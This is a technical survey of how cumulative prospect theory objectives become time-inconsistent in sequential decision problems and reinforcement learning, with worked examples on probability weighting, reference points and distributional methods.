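# Time inconsistency of cumulative prospect theory objectives in sequential decision problems

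## Cumulative prospect theory and plans that change

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) describes how people value risky prospects. In expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, a person multiplies the utility of each possible level of wealth by its probability and adds up the products. Under CPT, the person instead considers gains and losses relative to a reference point, is affected more by a loss than by an equal gain, and gives unlikely extreme outcomes more weight than their probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed CPT in *Advances in Prospect Theory* as a revision of their 1979 prospect theory. It has since spread from psychology and finance into control theory, telecommunications and reinforcement learning (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026, *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*).

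Tversky and Kahneman built cumulative prospect theory (CPT) for single choices, such as whether to accept a gamble. But many decisions come in sequence, as when an investor can sell on any day or a gambler can leave after any bet. When an agent in that position applies the CPT valuation to its final wealth, the plan it prefers at the outset is often not the one it prefers halfway through, even though everything so far has gone as it foresaw. Economists call this time inconsistency.

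### The value of a gamble

Take a gamble with a finite number of outcomes, measured from the reference point (the level of wealth or return that separates gains from losses). List them from worst to best as x₋ₘ, …, x₀ = 0, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₋ₘ, …, pₙ. Its CPT value is

V = Σ πᵢ v(xᵢ)

where v is the value function and πᵢ is the decision weight of outcome i. For a gain the weight is

πᵢ = w⁺(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w⁺(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ).

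The first bracket contains the probability of doing at least as well as xᵢ, and the second contains the probability of doing strictly better. The probability weighting function w⁺ transforms each probability, and the weight is the difference between the results. For a loss, a second function, w⁻, transforms the probability of doing at least as badly as xᵢ and the probability of doing strictly worse, and the weight is again the difference. If both functions left probabilities unchanged, every weight would equal pᵢ.

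The 1979 version of prospect theory had a flaw because it assumed that people weight each probability separately. Someone who overweights small probabilities in this way would give more total weight to ten separate 1% chances of slightly different prizes, all just under $100, than to a single 10% chance of $100. They would therefore prefer the gamble with ten prizes, even though every prize is smaller. Cumulative prospect theory rules out such choices by weighting cumulative probabilities instead, an idea that Tversky and Kahneman took from the economist John Quiggin's 1982 work.

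For the value function they proposed a power curve on each side of the reference point:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

Exponents below 1 make each further dollar count for less, whether won or lost. The multiplier λ, when it exceeds 1, produces loss aversion. The weighting function has one parameter:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

At γ = 1, the probability weighting function returns p unchanged. Smaller values of γ give it an inverted S shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between.

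Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who received a flat $25 and did not play for their winnings. A computer showed each student a gamble beside a list of sure amounts, and the point at which the student switched from gamble to cash gave the gamble's cash equivalent. The median student put a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. Fitted to each student separately, the two formulas gave a median exponent of 0.88 for gains and losses alike, a median λ of 2.25, and a median weighting parameter of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Later modellers often use one parameter for both sides; Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, takes the average, 0.65. The formula then yields these weights:

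| Probability p | w(p), gains (0.61) | w(p), losses (0.69) | w(p), average (0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.111 | 0.122 |
| 0.25 | 0.291 | 0.294 | 0.293 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.454 | 0.439 |
| 0.95 | 0.793 | 0.850 | 0.824 |

These numbers call for some caution. When the same student valued the same gamble in different sessions, the answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. Tversky and Kahneman also consider their formula reliable only for probabilities between about 0.05 and 0.95. They write that people may greatly overweight probabilities closer to zero or ignore them. A sequence of decisions can quickly produce probabilities outside that range. For example, five wins in a row at even odds have a probability of 1/32, or about 0.03.

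Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the theory with a game in which the player rolls one die, wins that many dollars if the number is even and loses that many if it is odd. The outcomes are −5, −3, −1, 2, 4 and 6, each with probability 1/6, and the average is a gain of 50 cents. With the median parameter estimates, the weights on the gains of 6, 4 and 2 are 0.239, 0.097 and 0.085, and those on the losses of 5, 3 and 1 are 0.231, 0.119 and 0.105. The gains contribute 1.64 and the losses −3.08. The total, −1.44, is the value of a sure loss of about 60 cents, so a player with these parameters would pay up to that amount to avoid a game that is favourable on average.

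### Weights as tastes

The weights need not be errors about probability. In Barberis's view, someone who prefers a 0.001 chance of $5,000 to a certain $5 knows that the chance is exactly 0.001, and the weight reflects their liking for lottery-like payoffs. Vaidanis and Kountouris instead describe systematic distortions in how people perceive probability.

The die game supports Barberis's reading, at least as an account of what the formula means. The player gives a roll of six more than twice the weight of a roll of four. No belief about the die could explain this, because the two faces would exchange weights if they exchanged prizes. The six weights also add up to about 0.87, whereas beliefs would have to add up to 1. The formula is compatible with several accounts of what people actually think. But the reading matters for what follows because, if the weights were mistaken beliefs, an agent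 that dropped its plan might simply have noticed a mistake. On Barberis's reading, the agent knows the odds on both occasions and still ranks its options differently.

### Decisions in sequence

The usual mathematical model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. At each date the process is in some state, and the agent picks an action and collects a reward. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The return is the total reward over the whole trajectory, with later rewards discounted in some models.

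An agent that maximizes the average return can find its best policy by working backwards. At the last date, it picks the best action in every state. One date earlier, it adds the reward of each action to the average value of the states that may come next, and picks the action with the largest sum. It repeats this step, called the Bellman recursion, back to the start. The resulting policy is best from the first state and from every state the agent may reach later, so an agent that reconsiders halfway has no reason to change its plan.

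Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average return with the CPT value of the return. Their running example is traffic light control, where the return reflects travellers' delays and the controller should serve people's actual preferences. The agent computes one CPT value from the probability distribution of the whole return under a policy. This whole-return objective has no Bellman recursion because the agent weights the probabilities of final totals, not those of single steps.

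### How a plan comes undone

A game with two coin tosses is enough to show the trouble. If the first toss lands tails, the game ends and pays nothing. If it lands heads, the player may take $100 or toss again for $200 or nothing. The reference point stays at the player's starting wealth throughout. With the median estimates v(100) is about 58 and v(200) about 106, and the table of weights supplies the rest:

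| Plan for the case of heads | Value before the first toss | Value after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Take $100 | 0.421 × v(100) = 24 | v(100) = 58 |
| Toss again for $200 | 0.291 × v(200) = 31 | 0.421 × v(200) = 45 |

Before the first toss the player prefers to toss again. After heads the same player prefers the $100.

The probability of ending with $200 under the second plan is always half the probability of ending with $100 under the first. These probabilities are 1/4 and 1/2 before the first toss, and 1/2 and 1 after it. An expected-utility maximizer therefore ranks the two plans the same way both times. For the CPT player, the ratio of the decision weights falls from 0.69 to 0.42, because the $100 becomes certain only after the toss. Certainty gets full weight, while a probability of 1/2 gets a weight of only 0.421.

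This result does not depend on losses or on the kink at the reference point. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, reach the same result with a theory that weights cumulative probabilities but has no reference point. In their problem, a person divides a sum of money between two chance events, one of the events occurs, and the person then divides the money placed on it between two further events. The best second division is always the planned one if the weighting function is linear, but may differ from the plan if the function is curved.

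Time inconsistency means that an agent no longer prefers the plan it preferred earlier, although nothing unforeseen has happened. Someone who plans a picnic but stays at home because of an unexpected storm warning is not time-inconsistent, because the plan did not cover the warning. The player in the coin game does learn that the first toss landed heads, but the plan already specified what to do in that case. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, includes the same restriction in her definition, which requires planned and actual choice to coincide in the absence of new information or involuntary error. Time inconsistency can arise with or without a change in tastes. In an example from the economist Peter Hammond, which Lotito discusses, a person plans to try a drug and stop in time, but addiction removes the wish to stop. The coin player has the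 same v and the same w before and after the toss, and only the probabilities have changed.

Impatience is the more familiar source of broken plans. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights each future date by how far off it is. He showed that the consumer will keep to the original plan at every later review only if the weights fall at a constant rate. Under what economists now call hyperbolic discounting, the weights fall steeply at first and more gently later, so a person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, a month later, take the $100 at once rather than wait a day. The passage of time alone causes this reversal, without any risk. The reversal in the coin game comes from the way chance resolves, and can occur even when the two tosses are seconds apart.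 Strotz deliberately left out risk, but his account of what a person can do about such a conflict also applies when risk is the cause.

### What an agent can do about it

Strotz distinguished a consumer who never notices the conflict from one who does. The consumer who notices can precommit, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz's own example was his choice to draw his salary over twelve months instead of nine, at the cost of some interest. Where no such device exists, the consumer can turn to what he called consistent planning, and choose the best plan among those that the later self will actually follow. These cases give the three standard types:

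- A naive agent makes the best plan afresh at every date and does not foresee that it will change it.
- A precommitted agent chooses the best plan at the start and is bound to carry it out.
- A sophisticated agent has no means of commitment, foresees its later choices and takes them as given.

Naive, precommitted and sophisticated players behave differently when offered a sure $45 to stay out of the coin game. The value of $45 is about 28, which lies between the two entries in the first column of values, 24 for taking $100 after heads and 31 for playing for $200. A naive player refuses the $45, planning to play for $200, but then takes the $100 after heads. This player has given up $45 for a prospect they valued less than $45 from the start. A precommitted player also refuses the $45, but tosses again after heads as planned. A sophisticated player knows that they would take the $100 after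 heads, which makes the game worth only 24 to them, so they accept the $45.

Hey and Panaccione trace the discussion of such types in risky choice to Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) and to the philosopher Edward McClennen's work of 1990. They credit both with the label "resolute" for a person who keeps to the first plan by resolve alone, without an outside device. In the coin game, a resolute player makes the same choices as a precommitted one. Lotito treats "myopic" and "naive" as synonyms, while Hey and Panaccione use "myopic" only for someone who takes each decision as if it were the last. Theorists disagree about whether changing one's plan in this way is irrational.

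All these agents share the whole-return objective and differ in foresight or in the power to bind themselves. A fourth response is to change the objective. The agent can apply the CPT valuation at each step to the value of the next state, working backwards from the last date. Prashanth and colleagues contrast their own objective with a nested one of this kind, which Kun Lin proposed in 2013. The nested objective has a recursion by construction, and the agent has no reason to abandon the plan it yields, but the agent's preferences are different. At the start of the coin game, a player with the whole-return objective gives the one-in-four chance of $200 a weight of 0.291, which is more than its probability, while a player who weights each toss separately gives it 0.421 × 0.421, or 0.177, which is less.

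## Why the value of a whole return cannot be computed step by step

The whole-return objective has no Bellman recursion because weighting probabilities can make the best way to continue from a state depend on how likely the agent was to reach it, or on what it would have received otherwise. An agent that works backwards chooses an action in a late state before considering how it might get there. This lets it compare a few actions in each state instead of whole plans, but the method is valid only when no such dependence exists.

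Expected utility meets this condition because it is linear in probabilities. Suppose an agent reaches some state with probability q and can continue from there in two ways. Seen from the start, the expected utility of a plan is

q × (expected utility of the continuation) + (1 − q) × (expected utility of everything else).

Switching from one continuation to the other changes only the first term, so the difference in value between the two plans at the start is q times the difference between the two continuations in the state itself. Both differences therefore have the same sign. For an agent with a curved weighting function w, q is inside w and does not factor out.

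### A sure 3,000 or a chance of 4,000

An example with only gains and a linear value function, v(x) = x, isolates the effect of probability weighting. The reference point is zero and the weighting parameter is 0.65. The agent has a 1/4 chance of reaching a node where it must choose between 3,000 for sure and a gamble that pays 4,000 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. If it does not reach the node, it receives nothing.

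Before chance has moved, a plan to gamble is a 0.20 chance of 4,000. Since w(0.20) is 0.260, the plan is worth about 1,040. A plan to take the sure amount is a 0.25 chance of 3,000, and w(0.25) is 0.293, so it is worth about 880. At the node the gamble is worth 4,000 × w(0.8), or about 2,560, and the sure amount is worth 3,000. The agent wants to gamble until it gets the opportunity. The three types deal with this as follows:

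| Agent | Plan at the start | Choice at the node | Prospect obtained | Its value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Gamble | Sure 3,000 | 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 880 |
| Precommitted | Gamble | Gamble | 4,000 with probability 0.20 | 1,040 |
| Sophisticated | Sure 3,000 | Sure 3,000 | 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 880 |

The naive and the sophisticated agent obtain the same prospect here and differ only in what they expect. The naive agent thinks it holds something worth 1,040. This belief becomes costly once the agent can pay to enter the game or trade one prospect for another. An agent that maximized its average return would gamble at both dates, because the gamble has the higher average at the node (3,200 against 3,000) and so also at the start (800 against 750).

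Varying the probability q of reaching the node shows how the preference turns around:

| Probability q of reaching the node | Plan to gamble: 4,000 × w(0.8q) | Plan to take the sure amount: 3,000 × w(q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,040 | 880 |
| 0.50 | 1,529 | 1,316 |
| 0.90 | 2,307 | 2,236 |
| 1.00 | 2,560 | 3,000 |

The two plans are equally good when q is about 0.93. An agent working backwards has to know q before it can choose an action at the node. But in most sequential problems, q depends on the agent's earlier actions, which it has not yet chosen.

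### A curved value function needs only a running total

The curve and the kink in the CPT value function cause a milder difficulty, because they can make the best action in the same state, at the same date, depend on what the agent has already collected. Suppose an agent has linear probability weighting and a value function that is straight except that losses count 2.25 times. In the last round, it is offered an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100. If its total so far is zero, the bet is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −37.5, so it refuses. If it is already 100 ahead, the bet leads to a total of 250 or zero, worth 125 on average, so it accepts rather than keep 100.

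The remedy is to add the date and the reward collected so far to the description of the state. In this augmented state the agent can work backwards again. Write x for the state, s for the reward so far, r(x, a) for the reward from action a, and q(x′ | x, a) for the probability that x′ comes next. At the last date, V(x, s) is v applied to the final total. At each earlier date n,

Vₙ(x, s) = maxₐ Σ q(x′ | x, a) Vₙ₊₁(x′, s + r(x, a)), where the sum runs over x′.

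*Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz, 2025) derives this recursion for an agent that maximizes the probability of reaching a target total. The derivation uses only the fact that the objective is a probability-weighted sum over final states and totals, so it works with v too. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion by a different method. It proves that an agent with this extra information can optimize any expected utility exactly if the horizon is finite and the agent does not discount rewards.

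Discounting makes it harder to track the accumulated reward. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) reports a theorem by Bäuerle and Rieder in which the agent tracks both the accumulated reward and the accumulated discount. Pires and colleagues instead rescale the running total at each step. Their method works only if scaling all amounts down by the same factor leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman's power functions meet this condition if gains and losses have the same exponent, as they do in the median estimates.

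A curved or kinked v therefore does not make the agent change its plan, as long as the reference point stays fixed. In the betting example, the agent plans at the start to bet in the last round if it is 100 ahead and to refuse if it is even, and it still prefers those choices when that round comes. If the reference point moves with the agent's wealth, the agent may then prefer different choices.

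### Weighting depends on what did not happen

With a non-linear w, the running total is no longer enough. Suppose an agent in the 3,000/4,000 example receives 5,000, instead of nothing, whenever it misses the node. The probability of reaching the node is still 1/4. Planning to gamble now yields at least 4,000 with probability 0.95 and 5,000 with probability 0.75, so it is worth 4,000 × w(0.95) + 1,000 × w(0.75), or about 3,895. Planning to take the sure amount guarantees 3,000 and adds 2,000 with probability 0.75, which is worth about 4,198, so the agent now plans to take the 3,000.

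In both versions the agent arrives at the same node on the same date with nothing collected, so the augmented state is identical. But under the best plan the agent gambles in one version and takes the sure amount in the other. A calculation that uses only the augmented state and what can happen afterward cannot give both answers.

A curved weighting function can avoid the conflict in one problem and still produce it in another. With w(p) = p², the probability q of reaching the node cancels when the agent gets nothing elsewhere, because w(0.8q) is always 0.64 × w(q). The agent then prefers the sure 3,000 both at the node and at the start. If it instead receives 5,000 on missing the node, it still prefers the sure 3,000 at the node, but at the start the plan to gamble is worth 4,172.5 and the plan to take the sure amount is worth 4,125.

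The augmented state holds enough information to carry out the best plan, though not enough to find it by working backwards. In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2024) consider problems with a finite horizon in which the state and the action fix the reward. They show that for any policy, however much of the past it uses, there is another that uses only the state, the date and the reward so far and produces the same distribution of the return. This second policy picks each action as often as the original does on average over all the histories that lead to the same augmented state. Because the CPT value depends only on the distribution of the return, an agent loses nothing by restricting itself to such policies, although it may have to randomize.

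Probability weighting also means that agents with linear or exponential utility functions can no longer safely ignore the running total. Under expected utility they can, because rewards already received do not affect how they rank the options ahead. Lepel and Barakat give examples in which an agent with an exponential value function and a curved w does worse if it ignores the total.

An exact recursion exists if the agent enlarges the state much further. In the version that Bäuerle and colleagues construct, the state is the entire probability distribution F over states and running totals at a given date. An action is a complete decision rule, which specifies what to do in every state with every total. Given F and a rule π, the distribution at the next date, T(F, π), follows with certainty, so the problem contains no chance at all. The recursion is

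Jₙ(F) = max over π of Jₙ₊₁(T(F, π)),

and at the last date J is the objective itself. They prove that this finds the best policy for any objective that is upper semicontinuous, a mild form of continuity that the CPT value satisfies when v and w are continuous. When the objective is linear in probabilities, Jₙ(F) splits into a sum with one term for each augmented state. The agent can maximize each term separately, F no longer affects the choice, and the recursion shrinks to the ordinary one. With a curved w the terms do not separate. The agent must then solve the problem for a continuum of possible distributions, even if the original problem has only a handful of states.

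This larger recursion yields the precommitted plan. In the original example, the distribution after the chance move gives the node probability 1/4, and the agent achieves J = 1,040 by gambling. When the distribution gives the node probability 1, the agent achieves J = 3,000 by taking the sure amount. An agent that carries out its first plan behaves as if it still faced the earlier distribution, including the 3/4 probability of not reaching the node. A naive agent that has reached the node assigns it probability 1 and solves the problem again. This change of distribution causes time inconsistency under probability weighting, but it does not affect an expected-utility maximizer's choice.

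### What no valuation can combine

The difficulty is not peculiar to the weighting function of Tversky and Kahneman. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, ask which valuations of risky payoffs can be consistent over time at all. They consider bounded payoffs that depend on an endless series of independent random draws, one at each date. A valuation c₀ assigns to each payoff X the sure amount that the agent considers equally good. It is law invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of X. It is time consistent if, for every later date t, there is a valuation cₜ such that

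c₀(X) = c₀(cₜ(X)).

So replacing a payoff with its later value must not change its value today. Kupper and Schachermayer also require cₜ to be local, meaning the later value in any event depends only on what X pays in that event.

Their theorem covers law-invariant valuations that are continuous, assign every sure amount its own value, and rise strictly whenever a payoff improves with positive probability and never worsens. A technical condition excludes valuations for which a small win could outweigh an equal loss however improbable the win. Within this class, a valuation is time consistent if and only if it has the form

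c₀(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

for some continuous and strictly increasing function u. This is the sure equivalent of an expected-utility maximizer. If the agent must also value every payoff exactly m higher when it receives an additional sure amount m, a second theorem leaves only the entropic family, in which u is exponential, with the plain average and the worst case as limits.

The theorem applies to cumulative prospect theory. If v and both weighting functions are continuous and strictly increasing, the sure equivalent of a prospect satisfies every condition except time consistency, which it satisfies only if the weighting is linear. In the example, the gamble at the node has a sure equivalent of 2,560. The agent values a 1/4 chance of 2,560 at about 751, but it values a 1/4 chance of the gamble itself at 1,040 when it evaluates the final payoffs directly.

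The result is stronger than it may first appear, because the later valuations cₜ do not have to be CPT values. An agent could adopt some entirely different rule after the start, and would still be unable to make it agree with its first valuation. It has to give up one of the three properties:

- A naive or a sophisticated agent gives up time consistency.
- A resolute agent gives up locality, since its willingness to gamble at the node depends on the chance it had of receiving nothing.
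- An agent with a nested valuation gives up law invariance. It values a 0.20 chance of 4,000 at 1,040 if the uncertainty resolves in one step, but at 751 if it resolves in two.

Kupper and Schachermayer leave open the possibility that a resolute agent can avoid inconsistency. They cite Machina for the claim that preferences like these lead to inconsistency, but add the condition that the agent does not update them adequately.

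*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes an infinite horizon and identifies a payoff solely by its final distribution. The theorem concerns consistency across all the payoffs in that setting, so a CPT agent need not change its mind in every problem. If the gamble at the node won with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8, the agent would prefer it both at the node (3,296 to 3,000) and at the start (1,141 to 880).

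### Why learning the whole distribution does not help

Distributional reinforcement learning does not solve this problem, even though it gives the learner enough information to compute a CPT value. A conventional learner stores the average return that follows each state and action, whereas a distributional learner stores the full probability distribution of that return. The CPT value is a function of this distribution, so a learner that knows the distribution exactly can compute the value.

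Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, show that this is not so. They study an idealized procedure that makes no approximation. Working backwards, it computes for each state and action the exact distribution of the remaining return, selects the action whose distribution scores highest on the chosen objective, and passes that distribution back to the previous date. The horizon is finite and there is no discounting. They ask for which objectives this procedure finds the best policy in every decision problem, and prove that the objective must have two properties:

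- Independence: if one distribution ranks above another, mixing each of them with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, does not reverse the ranking.
- Translation: if one distribution ranks above another, adding the same sure amount to both does not reverse the ranking.

Among objectives that change only slightly when probability mass moves slightly, only the average and the exponential utilities, (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)] for a return R, have both properties. This treats objectives that always produce the same ranking as equivalent. Marthe and colleagues conclude that the distributional procedure can optimize only what ordinary dynamic programming can already handle.

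A curved v generally violates translation, and a curved w violates independence. In the 3,000/4,000 example, the sure amount ranks above the gamble, but the ranking reverses when each is mixed with a 3/4 chance of nothing, which violates independence. This violation alone rules out computing the CPT value step by step, so the continuity condition need not be checked.

In the example, the learner knows both distributions perfectly at the node. It values the gamble at 2,560, less than the sure 3,000, so it keeps the sure amount and discards the gamble. At the start, this leaves it only a 1/4 chance of 3,000, worth 880, because the plan worth 1,040 required the gamble. Despite knowing both distributions, the learner loses the better plan because it chooses too early, using a ranking that holds only for an agent already at the node.

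Adding the running total to the state solves the problem with translation but not the one with independence. Marthe and colleagues note that this does not contradict their theorem, since it changes the state space, and that the resulting algorithms need much more computation. Pires and colleagues study a learner that has both the full distributions and the running total. They require a version of independence that they call indifference to mixtures. If one set of continuations is at least as good as another from every augmented state, it must remain at least as good when the agent's starting augmented state is random. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that this requirement guarantees that the Bellman operator, the rule that computes values at one date from those at the next, is monotone, so better continuations never produce a worse result earlier on.

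Every expected utility passes this test, and Pires and colleagues give examples of other objectives that can be optimized over a finite horizon. The CPT value with a curved w fails it, as the 3,000/4,000 example again shows. Pires and colleagues prove that for any objective that fails, there is a decision problem in which a learner already knows the return distributions of an optimal policy and picks the action that looks best at each step, but still ends up with an inferior policy.

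Full distributions do help with the easier task of evaluating a fixed policy. The learner then has no choices to make along the way, so it can apply the CPT formula once, to the distribution of the return from the start. In practice it must approximate that distribution, for example by storing a fixed number of quantiles. Marthe and colleagues bound the resulting error for expected utilities and for averages with reweighted probabilities. Their bound grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks in proportion to the number of quantiles, but it holds only for reweighting functions of limited steepness. The Tversky–Kahneman function becomes infinitely steep near 0 and 1, so the bound does not cover it. Prashanth and colleagues find that steepness also matters when they estimate the CPT value from simulated returns. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples if the weighting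 function has limited steepness, and more with the functions that fit human choices.

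## Reference points that move as a second source of changed plans

An agent with linear probability weighting can still abandon its plan if its reference point moves. Suppose such an agent has Tversky and Kahneman's value function with their median estimates of 0.88 for curvature and 2.25 for loss aversion. It has just lost 100 and can now take a fair bet to win or lose another 100.

If the agent still measures from its initial wealth, stopping is worth v(−100), or −129. The bet gives an even chance of a total of zero or −200, so it is worth half of v(−200), or −119. The agent bets because the second 100 lost reduces value by less than the first. If the reference point has moved to current wealth, stopping is worth zero. The bet is then an even chance of v(100) = 58 or v(−100) = −129, worth −36 on average, and the agent refuses it.

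The agent initially planned to bet if it lost, because linear weighting ranks the options the same way at the start as after the loss. If the reference point then moves unexpectedly, the agent breaks this plan. Its tastes have changed, as in Hammond's example of addiction, although it has learned nothing new about the odds or the prizes.

Probability weighting has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent must toss a fair coin once to win or lose 100, and may then toss again for the same stake. With the median weights and a fixed reference point, the plan to stop after a loss and continue after a win is worth −28 at the start, against −39 for continuing in both cases. But after a loss the agent prefers to continue, because the second toss is worth 0.454 × v(−200), or −108, and stopping is worth −129. After a win the agent prefers to stop, because stopping is worth 58 and the second toss only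 45.

| Agent | Plan for a loss | Choice after a loss | Plan for a win | Choice after a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved weighting, fixed reference point | Stop | Bet | Bet | Stop |
| Linear weighting, unforeseen reset to current wealth | Bet | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The naive agent with curved probability weighting plans to stop after a loss but keeps gambling to win the money back. An unforeseen reset of the reference point causes the opposite change, so an agent that planned to keep gambling after a loss stops instead.

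### Rules for the reference point

If the reference point is fixed, the agent has no change in it to foresee, and under linear probability weighting the agent follows its plans. Under a reset rule, the reference point moves to current wealth, either after every outcome or only at certain events, such as the sale of a share. Partial adaptation lies between these two and moves the reference point from R to R + a(X − R), where X is current wealth and a is between 0 and 1. After a loss of 100, the agent still takes the fair bet if a is below about one third.

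Lee, Kräussl and colleagues (2010), in *Why Do Investors Sell Losers*, studied partial adaptation in an experiment where participants repeatedly decided whether to hold or sell a losing investment. Reference points fell further when the total loss was larger and when participants had spent longer in a losing position. A single constant a does not separate the effect of time from the effect of the loss's size. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people adapt more to gains than to losses of the same size.

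Under a fourth rule, the reference point is what the person expected to happen. The person's own plan then helps to determine it.

An agent that foresees its reference point moving avoids a conflict between its current and later preferences only if it plans using the future reference point. It then judges the bet after a loss as its later self will, so it plans to refuse and does refuse. A sophisticated agent predicts that it will later refuse but still judges outcomes from today's reference point, so it would like to bind itself to bet after a loss.

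### Investors who do not foresee the movement

Most models of investment with a moving reference point assume that the investor foresees how it will move, and therefore yield time-consistent plans. Strub and Li (2020), in *Failing to Foresee the Updating of the Reference Point Leads to Time-Inconsistent Investment*, question this assumption because empirical evidence suggests that people often fail to foresee the updating. They compare optimal strategies with and without this foresight in a portfolio problem with discrete trading dates. An investor who foresees the updating solves one consistent problem, while an investor who fails to foresee it solves a new problem whenever the reference point has moved.

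*Multi-period investment strategies under Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2016), a pre-publication account of this research, reports that the time-inconsistent version produces realistic trading, including the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell winning shares too early and hold losing ones too long.

A single favourable bet shows how this can happen. The agent is 100 ahead or 100 behind, and can win 150 or lose 100 at even odds. Weighting is linear, and each cell gives the value of betting and then the value of stopping:

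| Position | Reference point at initial wealth | Moved a quarter of the way | Moved all the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ahead | 64 against 58: bet | 40 against 45: stop | −24 against 0: stop |
| 100 behind | −104 against −129: bet | −84 against −101: bet | −24 against 0: stop |

An agent that expects its reference point to stay fixed plans to bet after both the gain and the loss. If the reference point then moves a quarter of the way, the agent stops after the gain and continues after the loss, because giving back part of the gain would now count as a loss, while most of the earlier loss is still left to win back. If the reference point resets completely, the agent stops in both cases. Partial updating that the agent does not foresee can therefore produce the disposition effect, and stronger adaptation to gains would make the effect more likely.

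Here the agent keeps a losing position because it planned to, whereas under probability weighting it keeps the position after planning to sell. Observed trades alone cannot separate the two explanations, so a test must also record plans. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) does so, and reports that naivety about updating does not fit its results.

### Plans that create their own reference point

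Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, take the reference point to be the rational expectations a person held in the recent past. The person's plan determines what they expect, and those expectations affect which actions they prefer. A personal equilibrium is a plan that the person will carry out given the expectations it creates. The lecture slides *Expectations Based Ref Points* (2024) emphasize that this is a constraint on plans, and that a plan that meets it need not be the best one.

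Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, extend the idea to many periods. In period t the person receives

uₜ = m(cₜ) + Σ γₜ,τ N(Fₜ,τ | Fₜ₋₁,τ), where the sum runs over the periods τ from t onward.

Here m is the ordinary utility of consumption cₜ, and Fₜ,τ is the person's belief in period t about consumption in period τ. The function N compares the new belief with the previous one, percentile by percentile, and counts bad news more heavily than good news. The weight γₜ,τ is 1 for current consumption and may be smaller for news about later periods. By the next period the new belief has fully replaced the old one as the reference point. The person maximizes the expected sum of these utilities, using unweighted probabilities.

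A numerical example shows why the best plan may fail. A person has 100 to spend over two periods, and consumption utility m is logarithmic. Gains relative to expectations carry the same weight as consumption utility, and losses carry 2.25 times that weight. News about the second period has weight γ = 0.3.

The best plan is to spend 50 in each period. Suppose the person enters period 1 expecting this and considers spending slightly more. The changes in consumption utility cancel. For each unit of utility shifted forward, the pleasant surprise adds 1 and the bad news about period 2 subtracts 0.3 × 2.25, or 0.675. The person therefore spends more than 50 in period 1, so a rational person could not have expected an equal split. With these preferences, the equal split is credible only if γ is at least 1/2.25, or about 0.44.

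In this example, the credible plans are those to spend between 54.4 and 71.4 in period 1. A person who planned to spend less than 54.4 would end up spending more than planned, and one who planned to spend more than 71.4 would end up spending less than planned. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the person picks the best credible plan, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. Here that plan is to spend 54.4 now and 45.6 later. A person who could commit would choose to spend 50 now and 50 later.

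The person foresees everything, and the planning self and the acting self use the same utility function. They conflict because expectations are already fixed when the person acts. A different plan would have changed those expectations, but a deviation in period 1 comes too late to change them, so the person experiences it as a surprise.

Uncertainty about wealth can make overspending worse. If wealth is known, a definite plan discourages overspending, because any cut to later consumption is a clear loss. If wealth is uncertain, the person already expects that consumption may be higher or lower, so a cut is less clearly a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin show that some people who would not overspend at any level of wealth known in advance would overspend at every level when wealth is uncertain. Pagel applies these preferences to a whole lifetime and finds that such overconsumption makes consumption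 decline towards the end of life.

The timing of information also affects value. Suppose a person will consume 0 or 1 with equal probability, losses again count 2.25 times as much as gains, and early news has full weight. Learning the outcome all at once lowers expected gain-loss utility by 0.31. Receiving a signal that is right 75% of the time, then learning the outcome later, lowers it by 0.39. The distribution of consumption is the same in both cases, so the valuation is not law invariant.

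Even with rational expectations, the model may not yield a single prediction. In an investment problem with logarithmic utility, Guasoni and Meireles-Rodrigues (2023) find several personal equilibria when the horizon is shorter than about 5.2 years, and the range of initial shareholdings widens as the horizon shrinks. Choosing the preferred equilibrium narrows the range, but assumes that the person arrives at the most favourable credible beliefs. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that this assumption is often too strong.

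### Realized and paper losses

Applying a reset rule requires knowing what triggers the reset. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, proposed that the reset depends on whether a loss is realized, meaning that money has moved between accounts, or exists only on paper. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether people take more or less risk after losing.

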